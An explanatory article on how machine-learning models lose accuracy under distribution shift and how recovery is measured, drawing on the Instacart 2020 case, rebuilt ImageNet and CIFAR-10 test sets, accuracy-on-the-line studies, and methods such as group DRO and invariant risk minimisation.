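# How learned models lose accuracy under distribution shift, and how fast they can recover

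## What is distribution shift, and what counts as recovery?

A machine-learning model is a prediction rule that a computer fits to past examples. Distribution shift is a change in the data between those examples and the cases where people later use the rule, and it usually makes the predictions less accurate. Researchers use both learning theory and measurement to study how much accuracy a model loses and how quickly retraining or other adaptation restores it.

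Instacart, a North American grocery-delivery company, experienced an abrupt distribution shift in March 2020. Its shoppers collect orders from other companies' stores, so it relies on a model to predict whether an item will be on the shelf. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that from mid-March the model's accuracy metric fell from 93% to 61%, as customers stockpiled toilet paper, wipes, eggs and cheese. Instacart had been training the model on several weeks of records of whether shoppers found each item. It cut this to at most ten days of records, because older ones reflected habits that people had dropped. It also recomputed its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned the model's settings. By 9 June the metric was about 85%.

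Three quantities describe such an episode. The *initial loss* is the drop in performance right after the shift, before any adaptation, which here was 32 percentage points. The *recovery time* is the number of steps or examples until performance reaches a stated level and stays there. It depends on the level chosen: Instacart's metric took at most about twelve weeks to reach 85%, but did not return to 93% in that time. The *residual gap* is the part of the loss that remains however long the given method keeps adapting. We can't infer it from the metric being eight points below its old level in June, because the metric might have kept rising and some of the shortfall may have had nothing to do with the model.

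### What can change

Let X be the input and Y the label. For Instacart, X is whatever the company knows about an item in a store, and Y is whether the item was found. A distribution gives the frequency of every combination of X and Y. P is the source distribution, before the shift, and Q is the target distribution, after it. n_P and n_Q are the numbers of labelled examples from each. Engineers fit a model on training data and estimate its accuracy on test data, which they keep out of the fitting. If both sets come from P, a good test score doesn't guarantee good accuracy on Q.

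Any joint distribution factors in two equivalent ways, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses to sort the types of shift:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the distribution of labels for a given input, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs within a given class. Each of the three standard types of shift changes one factor of the joint distribution and keeps the other.

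- Covariate shift changes how often the inputs occur: Q(X,Y) = Q(X) P(Y|X). Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, give the example of a business that makes predictions from socio-economic data while the demographics of its customers change.
- Label shift changes how often the classes occur: Q(X,Y) = Q(Y) P(X|Y). Flu is commoner in winter, but its symptoms are the same as in summer.
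- Concept shift changes the relation of labels to inputs, and in its pure form nothing else: Q(X,Y) = P(X) Q(Y|X). When tax law changes, a return that was compliant last year may not be compliant now.

Label shift changes P(Y|X) as well as P(Y). Suppose 90% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of other patients do. If 10% of patients have flu, a patient with a fever has a 50% chance of having it. If half of patients have flu, that chance rises to 90%. A model fitted in summer, when flu is rare, will therefore underestimate the probability of flu in winter. The new class frequencies are all that is needed to correct this error, but they are not enough to correct for concept shift.

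Terms vary between fields. Research on data streams often uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. In *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022) call a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift.

Any of these changes can be abrupt or gradual. Webb and colleagues contrast an abrupt market crash with a recession, in which share prices move slowly over a long period. The analyst has to choose the maximum duration of a shift that counts as abrupt. Recovery time can be counted from the date of an abrupt shift. Under drift, a shift that proceeds in many small steps, Q keeps changing while the model adapts, so it makes more sense to measure how far behind the model stays. Instacart had some of each. The jump in March was followed by further changes, including the protests of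 early June, which altered shopping patterns and store opening hours within a week.

This is why the training window was hard to choose. Instacart's machine learning director, Sharath Rao, described it to Vanian as a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. Learning theory gives an exact form of this trade-off. Instacart later replaced the single window with a model that combines a long-term pattern over 7 to 180 days, a recent trend over half a day to 30 days, and the latest observation of the item.

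Real shifts seldom involve only one type of change. In March 2020, people ordered a different mix of goods, and a packet of toilet paper with an unremarkable sales history was also less likely to be in stock. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics have found pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient for common tasks, and analyses shifts that combine them. The mix depends on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs predominate in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, while changes in P(Y|X) predominate in tabular data, where important variables are often missing. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), it is impossible to distinguish label shift from covariate shift using data alone.

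With some labels from Q, though, it is possible to divide up the damage. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, take a model that predicts employment from census data. It was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% of the time in Maryland. Write R_P(x) for the model's expected loss at input x when labels follow P, and R_Q(x) for the same when they follow Q. Let S be a distribution over inputs that are common in both states, and E an average over the distribution in its subscript. Then the rise in loss from P to Q is the sum of three terms:

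(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term grows when Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia, and reweighting the old examples may help. The middle term is large when people with the same recorded characteristics have different chances of a job in the two states, and the remedy is new labels or additional variables. The last term comes from kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data, and the remedy is to collect examples of them. Cai and colleagues concede that the split between the first and last terms is somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on the choice of S.

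### Why raw accuracy misleads

The middle term can be large for a reason that retraining cannot fix. Noise or unrecorded causes often make labels uncertain even for someone who knows the distribution perfectly. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its theory from the start. If shoppers find a brand of toilet paper on 19 visits out of 20, the best prediction is "found", and it is wrong 5% of the time. If they find it on only 12 visits out of 20, the best prediction is still "found", but it is wrong 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on this item has dropped by 35 points even though its prediction is still the best one available.

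So Instacart's 85% may mean that the model still fitted the new conditions poorly, or that availability had become harder to predict. Instacart later gave support to both explanations, writing that rapidly fluctuating stock made prediction more difficult and that its model architecture at the time struggled to keep pace. During such crises, Instacart also adjusts the thresholds that decide which items the app offers. A stricter threshold hides doubtful items, so shoppers find more of what customers order even if the model's predictions stay the same. Vanian describes the 85% as a metric for evaluating how many items shoppers find, and such a metric could rise without any improvement in the model.

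To separate the readings one needs a comparison on Q itself. The *risk* of a model on a distribution is its expected loss there. For a classifier it is usually the probability of a wrong label, as in *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), and so one minus the accuracy. *Excess risk* is the model's risk minus the risk of a stated competitor on the same distribution. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, use the strongest competitor there is, the Bayes classifier, which picks the likelier label for every input:

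excess risk of h on Q = err_Q(h) − err_Q(h*)

Here h is the model, h* the Bayes classifier, and err_Q the error rate on Q.

If we treat Instacart's metric as plain accuracy, its model's risk rose from 7% before the pandemic to 15% in June. The best possible predictor's risk is missing, so this example uses invented values. If that risk was 5% before the pandemic, the model's excess risk was 2 points. If it was still 5% in June, the excess had grown to 10 points and the model was badly out of date. If it had risen to 14%, the excess was 1 point, and the model fitted the new conditions better than it had fitted the old ones.

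Comparing a score on P with a score on Q can also mislead, because Q may be harder for any model. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, includes a model that finds wheat heads in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count anywhere. If the North American fields are harder, even a model trained on them would score below the European figure, and the raw drop would overstate the harm due to the shift. *WILDS* therefore keeps the test images fixed and varies the training data. A model trained only on source images reached 49.6% accuracy on the target images, while one trained on images from both distributions reached 63.3%, so at least 13.7 points were recoverable.

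### Recovered compared with what?

Excess risk is measured against a competitor, and there are several reasonable choices. The most demanding is the best possible predictor. The next is the best model in the class, such as the best decision tree of a given size, because no amount of data will make a small tree more accurate than that. The least demanding is the best model that the adaptation method can reach. This may be worse still, because a method that only ever uses ten days of data is limited by that small sample however long it runs. Suppose a model's risk on Q is now 15%, and we count it as recovered when its risk is within one percentage point of its competitor's.

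| Competitor on Q | Competitor's risk | Model's excess risk | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible predictor | 8% | 7 points | No |
| Best model in the class | 12% | 3 points | No |
| Best model the method can reach | 14% | 1 point | Yes |

Every row describes the same model. Its excess over the best possible predictor is 7 points. Waiting will remove 1 point, a better method would remove 2 more, and removing the other 4 would require a richer class of models. The residual gap is therefore 6 points against the best possible predictor and 2 against the best model in the class. It is zero by construction against the best model the method can reach, so that comparison can be used to measure how long recovery takes but not to judge whether the method was a good one.

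In experiments the competitor's risk is rarely known. Shaker and Hüllermeier, in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, call this the missing baseline and address it by running the same learner on three streams at once. One stream comes entirely from P, another entirely from Q, and a third changes from P to Q, for example from ratings of red wine to ratings of white. The learner trained only on Q provides the standard for recovery. Recovery starts when performance on the changing stream falls below 95% of the P curve, and ends when it reaches 95% of the Q curve. By that rule, Instacart's 85% would count as recovered if a model trained only on post-shift data could reach 88%, because 95% of 88 is 83.6, but not if such a model could reach 93%.

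Haug and colleagues compare the model with its own past performance, which is simpler and needs no second model. Their restoration time ends at the first step after the shift when the loss is no higher than its average over a window before the shift. A single lucky step can meet this criterion, so the definition of recovery time above also requires performance to stay at the level. The model may also be unable to reach its old level on Q, as was perhaps the case for Instacart.

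A return to the old error rate can also be too easy a standard for recovery, because a learner may keep improving beyond it. Webb and colleagues generated streams in which each of 243 combinations of attributes belonged to exactly one class, so a perfect predictor would have had zero risk throughout. After 100,000 examples, they changed only how often the combinations occurred. The error of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive, jumped, then eventually fell below the level it reached without a shift. Some combinations had been too rare for the tree to learn, and the shift made them common. A million examples later, in 1,000 pairs of streams, the tree that had gone through a large shift had lower error in 126 pairs, the undisturbed tree had lower error in 75, and the rest were ties.

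### What feedback a deployed model gets

All of these measures require labels from Q, which a model in use may get immediately, late, or never. A forecast of electricity demand for the next hour can be checked an hour later. Stream experiments usually assume that labels arrive immediately, so each example first tests the model and then, with its label, updates it. In fraud detection, Haug and colleagues point out that a bank may not recognise a fraudulent payment for days or weeks. Meanwhile, the model keeps making errors that nobody can count, and the labels may describe a past distribution by the time they arrive. A classifier of satellite images may get no labels unless someone pays for them.

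All of this can occur in one system, such as Instacart's. Its shoppers scan millions of items a day, and each scan or "not found" mark is a label. In the older system, these labels took several hours to reach the model, and the catalogue was hundreds of times larger than the number of labels, so most items had few or none. The newer model may have to pool 180 days of sales from stores across the country for a rarely bought product, while seven days of sales from a single busy store can be enough for bananas.

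## How much accuracy do models lose when the data change?

A model that is not updated can lose more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the data change in ways a person would hardly notice. The best-known evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each collection and scored existing models on it.

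### Two rebuilt test sets

Recht and colleagues copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original images came from, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students took the place of the paid students who had labelled the originals. For ImageNet, the team used photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the photographs following the original instructions. The new test sets held 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

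Every model was less accurate on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss equaled about five years of progress.

| Model | Collection | Old test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
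| PNASNet (best) | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Chance cannot explain this drop, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is at most about one point. The newest models also gained more on the new images than on the old ones. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. This is evidence against a more worrying explanation, that developers had tuned their models to the old test sets for so long that the old scores meant little. In that case, the newest models should have gained little or nothing on the new images. The ranking of the models also hardly changed, and AlexNet, for example, was 64th on both ImageNet tests.

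Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly, so the score depends on small details of how annotators select photographs. But Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people classified both ImageNet test sets about equally well. The best possible predictor would therefore probably lose little accuracy, which would make most of the models' drop excess risk.

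### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether the steady relation between old and new scores was peculiar to rebuilt test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on P with its accuracy on Q.

They stretched both scales with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so the transform turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and on the raw scale a straight line can only hold over a limited range. On the probit scale, the models lay close to one line for each pair of distributions:

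Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + b

The line fit the results almost perfectly for several shifts. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test, 0.995 for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog added, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, it was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet but only 0.536 among the others. Tuning a model, stopping its training early or giving it less data from P moved it along the same line. In experiments on CIFAR-10, even models trained on only 1% of the training images stayed on that line.

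Miller and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which such a line must appear. Take two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs of each form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy on P is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so the probit of its accuracy is θ·μ/σ, the distance from a cloud's centre to the decision boundary in standard deviations. Now let the shift multiply the mean by α and the standard deviation by γ, and add to the mean a vector of length β in a random direction Δ. Then:

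Φ⁻¹(acc_Q) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_P) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/√d because a random direction in high dimensions is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of it. If the slope is 0.7, a model with 84.1% accuracy on P has about 75.8% on Q, and a model with 97.7% has about 91.9%. The better model loses fewer points (5.8 compared with 8.3), as on the rebuilt test sets.

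The derivation assumes that the shift changes the size of the clouds but not their shape, so exceptions may occur when the shape changes. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding equal noise in every direction changes the shape. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to CIFAR-10, R² was 0.44. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, it rose to 0.93.

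Camelyon17 is a more serious exception. The task is to tell whether a tissue image contains tumour tissue, and the images come from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate at the hospitals they had trained on ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread. A new hospital choosing among these models would learn almost nothing from their in-distribution accuracy.

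### Distance above the line

Where a line does hold, it separates two reasons for a good score on Q: a model may simply be more accurate everywhere, or it may lose less than its accuracy on P would lead one to expect. Taori and colleagues call the second quality *effective robustness*. Let L(x) be the accuracy on Q that the line gives for a standard model with accuracy x on P. For a model f,

effective robustness of f = acc_Q(f) − L(acc_P(f))

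Recht and colleagues fitted the straight line L(x) = 1.11x − 20.2 to the raw ImageNet scores. Two invented models show how effective robustness is calculated from it. Model A scores 80% on the old test and 71% on the new one. The line gives 68.6%, so A's effective robustness is 2.4 points. Model B scores 84% and 72%. The line gives 73.0%, so B's effective robustness is −1.0 points. B is still the better choice for the new images, but A lost less accuracy than a standard model with the same score on the old test would.

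Taori and colleagues measured this for 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to make them robust. Most of these techniques brought no effective robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources, even when they helped against artificial blur or noise. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on much more data, but their advantage was small. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. Another model, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below it.

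A model can also gain effective robustness by becoming less accurate. On video frames, models trained to resist deliberate tampering with their inputs averaged 6.7 points above the line. But those with the ResNet-50 design were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore also require a useful technique to raise accuracy on Q.

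### When the correlation turns negative

Higher accuracy on P can also go with lower accuracy on Q, unlike in the cases so far, where the two rose together or were largely unrelated. Suppose most waterbirds in the training photographs appear over water and most land birds over land, and the test photographs reverse this. A model that relies more on the background will then be more accurate on P and less accurate on Q.

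Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in Camelyon17 and in four of five other datasets, one of which has this same arrangement of birds. For Camelyon17, they took ten networks and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions that were more accurate at the known hospitals were less accurate at the new one. The differences on P were small, but they became obvious when the team added models it had trained to rely on different features.

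According to Teney and colleagues, earlier studies missed this because they compared different network designs after a fixed amount of training. When the team plotted its own networks this way, the falling trends disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on P and very different accuracy on Q.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that a reversal occurs when a model memorises wrong labels and can also use features that are irrelevant to the task or only accidentally related to it. They tested this on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, and replaced labels at random with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on P tended to have lower accuracy on Q. The correlation was positive without the wrong labels, and positive but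 weaker when the labels were noisy but the networks had not memorised them all. Few curated datasets have nearly this much label noise, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how common reversals are.

Their theorem describes why memorisation is harmful. Take a linear classifier with weights w, and let the shift change only the irrelevant features. Let k be the number of irrelevant features to which the classifier gives some weight. Each of these weights has a size between τ and M. The shift moves the features against their weights by at least γ on average, with random variation of size σ in each. Let C be the highest score that the classifier gives to any input it labels positive. The shift lowers the score by at least γτk on average, while the random part of the change grows only as fast as σM√k. If C is at most γτk, then the probability that the shift flips a positive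 prediction is at least

1 − exp(−(γτk − C)² / (2σ²M²k))

With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, the bound is 0 for 20 irrelevant features, 71% for 40 and over 99% for 80. A classifier that memorises wrong labels uses irrelevant features to tell those examples apart, so more training data can do harm. In a simulation with a fixed rate of wrong labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised accuracy on P and lowered it on Q.

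A positive correlation across a whole test set may also hide a negative one in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormal chest X-rays and tested them on images from a hospital system that none had trained on. Across all the new images, the correlation between accuracy on P and on Q was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to search for the subset with the most negative correlation, and it found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. Such subsets made up about half of a collection of online comments, but only 6% of a collection of drawings and photographs.

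The algorithm was looking for a negative correlation, so finding one is not surprising. Two checks make the result more convincing. The researchers measured the correlation on models they had not used in the search, and neither random subsets nor the most frequently misclassified images gave the same pattern. The subsets also have some medical meaning, since the models that were better overall were worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. Salaudeen and colleagues first wrote that the overall correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling such groups, but changed this to "can be" in the published version.

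Whether the line holds therefore depends on what a test set contains. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on accidental correlations, and proves that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks still show the line, which suggests that they don't test for this kind of failure. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies a shift that does test for it, in which the link between a record's source and its label changes. Across five training runs, a model's accuracy on its worst group before the shift was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the worst group afterwards, whereas the size of the shift was a good one.

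### Losses over time

The shifts above are mostly between places or ways of collecting data. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) meas­ures how well models trained on past data perform on data from later years. Two of its six tasks use the same hospital records. The in-distribution score comes from held-out examples from the training years. For deaths in hospital, the score is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The other scores are accuracies.

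| Task | Training years | Training-year score | Later score | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school portraits | 1930 to 1969 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 2002 to 2015 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital | 2008 to 2013 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 2008 to 2013 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | up to 2015 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
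| Field of a research preprint | from 2007 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

Yao and colleagues put the average drop at 20%, but the six drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the score on the training years. Even this lower average overstates what a typical model would lose, because the team only accepted datasets on which performance fell substantially. Some figures are also uncertain, such as the later score for deaths in hospital, which had a standard deviation of 9 points over three training runs.

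The loss grew with time for the satellite images and both hospital tasks, but not always for the school portraits. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 were more accurate on those from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. Fashions can return, so the number of years since training is only a rough guide to the distance between P and Q.

Benchmarks like this use old records, and measurements on systems in use are harder to interpret. Google's model for estimating the incidence of flu from people's searches performed very well in 2008 but predicted double the true incidence in 2013, as Yao and colleagues recount. This is an error in an estimated quantity, so it can't be compared directly with the drops in the table. Instacart's loss of 32 points in 2020 was larger than any of those drops, though part of it may have come from stock that was harder for any model to predict. The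 hospital tasks avoid some of these problems because the researchers knew every outcome and could score the same model on both periods, but these tasks don't measure what happens once doctors act on the predictions.

### Vision-language models in 2026

Newer models train on far more varied data than the ImageNet classifiers did. They still lose accuracy, but different changes cause the losses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open-weight vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The models had 4 to 30 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. The researchers altered the images in 133 ways: 42 kinds of damage at three strengths each, and seven on-or-off changes, such as flipping the image. They used 869 questions from MMBench, which mainly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests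 professional knowledge. The main results cover nine of the models.

| Change to the image | Drop on MMBench (points) | Drop on MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing colour | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Weak "glass" blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Inverting colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Worst change for each model | 26.3 to 33.9 | 5.6 to 14.5 |

How bad an image looks to a person is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses. Heavily darkening the image lowered accuracy on MMBench by 1.6 points, while a weak blur that shuffles nearby pixels lowered it by five times as much. The largest losses came from enlarging the image by interpolation and from warping it. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy. The worst drop was 26.3 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 29.4 points for one with 30 billion. The drops on MMMU-Pro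 are smaller partly because the image matters less there. Removing the image lowered accuracy by 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro and 46.7 points on MMBench.

Even a perfect model might suffer some of these losses. The researchers left the questions and answers unchanged, so if a question asks what is on the left of a picture, flipping the picture horizontally makes the recorded answer wrong. Severe damage to a picture can also remove the information needed to answer the question. Both problems lower the best possible score, so the raw drop in score is larger than the rise in excess risk.

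Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, avoided this problem by leaving the evidence in each picture intact. They used an image generator to add something true but irrelevant, such as an extra note beside a chart. People then checked every result and kept 506 pictures in which the right answer had not changed. All ten models the team tested became less accurate.

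| Model | Original images | With distraction | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9% to 83.4% | 61.3% to 75.3% | 8.1 to 12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning lost more accuracy to distractions than the models they were built on in all six comparisons. The smaller differences are uncertain because one percentage point is only about five questions. The written answers suggest that attending to the distraction contributes to the errors, since GPT-5 mentioned it in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones. But under ordinary damage such as blur and noise, the reasoning models lost about as much as the others. On six general benchmarks,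 this damage lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 73.0% to 60.7%, and the five models built on it fell by similar amounts.

Some older gaps have narrowed. Many 2026 models lose little accuracy under changes of brightness, noise and compression, which were standard tests for earlier classifiers, though strong noise still lowered the Gemma model's MMBench score by 12.9 points. Accidental correlations remain a problem. The best vision-language model in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) scored 37.9% on images chosen because such correlations mislead models.

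The accuracy gap between photographs and drawings may have narrowed simply because web-scale training data contain both. To test this, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) divided LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, into natural images and renditions such as drawings. When trained on only one kind, CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, generalised about as poorly as ImageNet classifiers. Much of its usual advantage therefore came from training on the same kind of image used to test it.

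## Which training choices make the loss smaller?

Before a shift, developers have no examples from Q, but they can still prepare through their choice of training objective and training data. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on examples from P. The alternatives all require extra information about what may change, such as a list of groups, several source distributions, pairs of matching examples, or more varied data.

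### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average loss on P with the worst average loss over a set U of distributions that the developer considers possible:

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(θ; X, Y)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. If training reduces the maximum to r, the model's risk is at most r on every distribution in U. The guarantee does not cover distributions outside U. Making U very large is a poor remedy because it lowers accuracy to protect against shifts that will never happen.

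Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, build the uncertainty set U from groups that the developer names in advance. U contains every mixture of these groups. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and the objective reduces to minimising the loss on the worst group.

This example uses the waterbirds and land birds again, with invented numbers. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs and doesn't in the other 5%. A bird's shape gives the right answer 85% of the time in both groups.

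| Classifier relies on | Error, background matches | Error, background doesn't match | Average error on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Shape | 15% | 15% | 15% |

ERM selects the classifier that uses the background, while group DRO selects the one that uses the bird's shape. Group DRO lowers the worst group's error from 100% to 15% but triples the average error on P. It gives a lower error on Q if mismatched photographs make up more than 15% of Q. If they make up half of Q, for example, the background classifier's error is 50% and the shape classifier's is 15%. But if fog hides the birds' shapes, the errors within each group change and Q is no longer a mixture of the two groups, so the shape classifier's error can exceed 15%.

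Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on a real version of this task, on classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), and on judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another (MultiNLI). Each group, such as blond men, combined a label with a misleading attribute.

| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
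| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The group DRO figures come from training that stopped early. With the usual long training, group DRO got 41.1% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, the same as ERM, though it did raise the Waterbirds figure to 76.9%. A large network can fit every training example, including the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO little to improve. Stopping early, or strongly penalising large weights, prevents this perfect fit. Neither step helps by itself. ERM with early stopping got only 6.7% of the worst Waterbirds group right, because the rare group was the first to lose accuracy. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) reports similar or slightly better worst-group accuracy on five datasets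 from adding noise to the training steps, so it may not matter much which method is used to restrain training.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and the groups must be relevant to the shift that occurs. *Topology-aware Robust Optimization for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that the groups with the highest training loss do not necessarily resemble Q. A group might be hard only because its labels are noisy, in which case focusing on it would not help.

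### Predicting from stable features

The shape classifier worked in both groups because the relation between shape and label was the same in both. Invariant prediction is meant to find such features automatically by comparing several source distributions, which researchers call environments, such as different hospitals or years. A feature is suspect if its relation to the label varies between environments.

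Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this into an objective. Let φ turn an input into features, let w predict the label from those features, and let R_e be the risk in environment e. IRM minimises

Σ_e R_e(w∘φ), provided that w is the best predictor on top of φ in every environment

This is hard to compute, so the practical version lets φ output the prediction itself and adds a penalty of strength λ:

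Σ_e [ R_e(φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(s·φ) at s = 1)² ]

The penalty is zero when multiplying all predictions by a common factor s would not lower any environment's risk. This condition is much weaker than the original because it checks only one number per environment, whereas true invariance requires the average label to be the same across environments at every value of φ.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows the consequences in an example with two binary inputs and a label that is 1 or −1. The first input agrees with the label 90% of the time, both in training and after the shift. The second agrees 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in another, and 10% after the shift. The loss is half the squared error.

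| Method | Loss in the training environments | Loss after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as defined | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, practical version | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version does worse than ERM after the shift because it relies more on the unstable input, in a way that happens to satisfy the penalty in both training environments. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) explains that the relaxed condition allows extra predictors, and training selects them when their loss is lower. Even infinitely many training environments would not solve the problem in this example. All three trained predictors give the same yes-or-no answers, so the harm is to the model's confidence. In another of Kamath and colleagues' examples, where the unstable input was the stronger signal in training, the practical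 version found the right predictor, while ERM was wrong 90% of the time after the shift.

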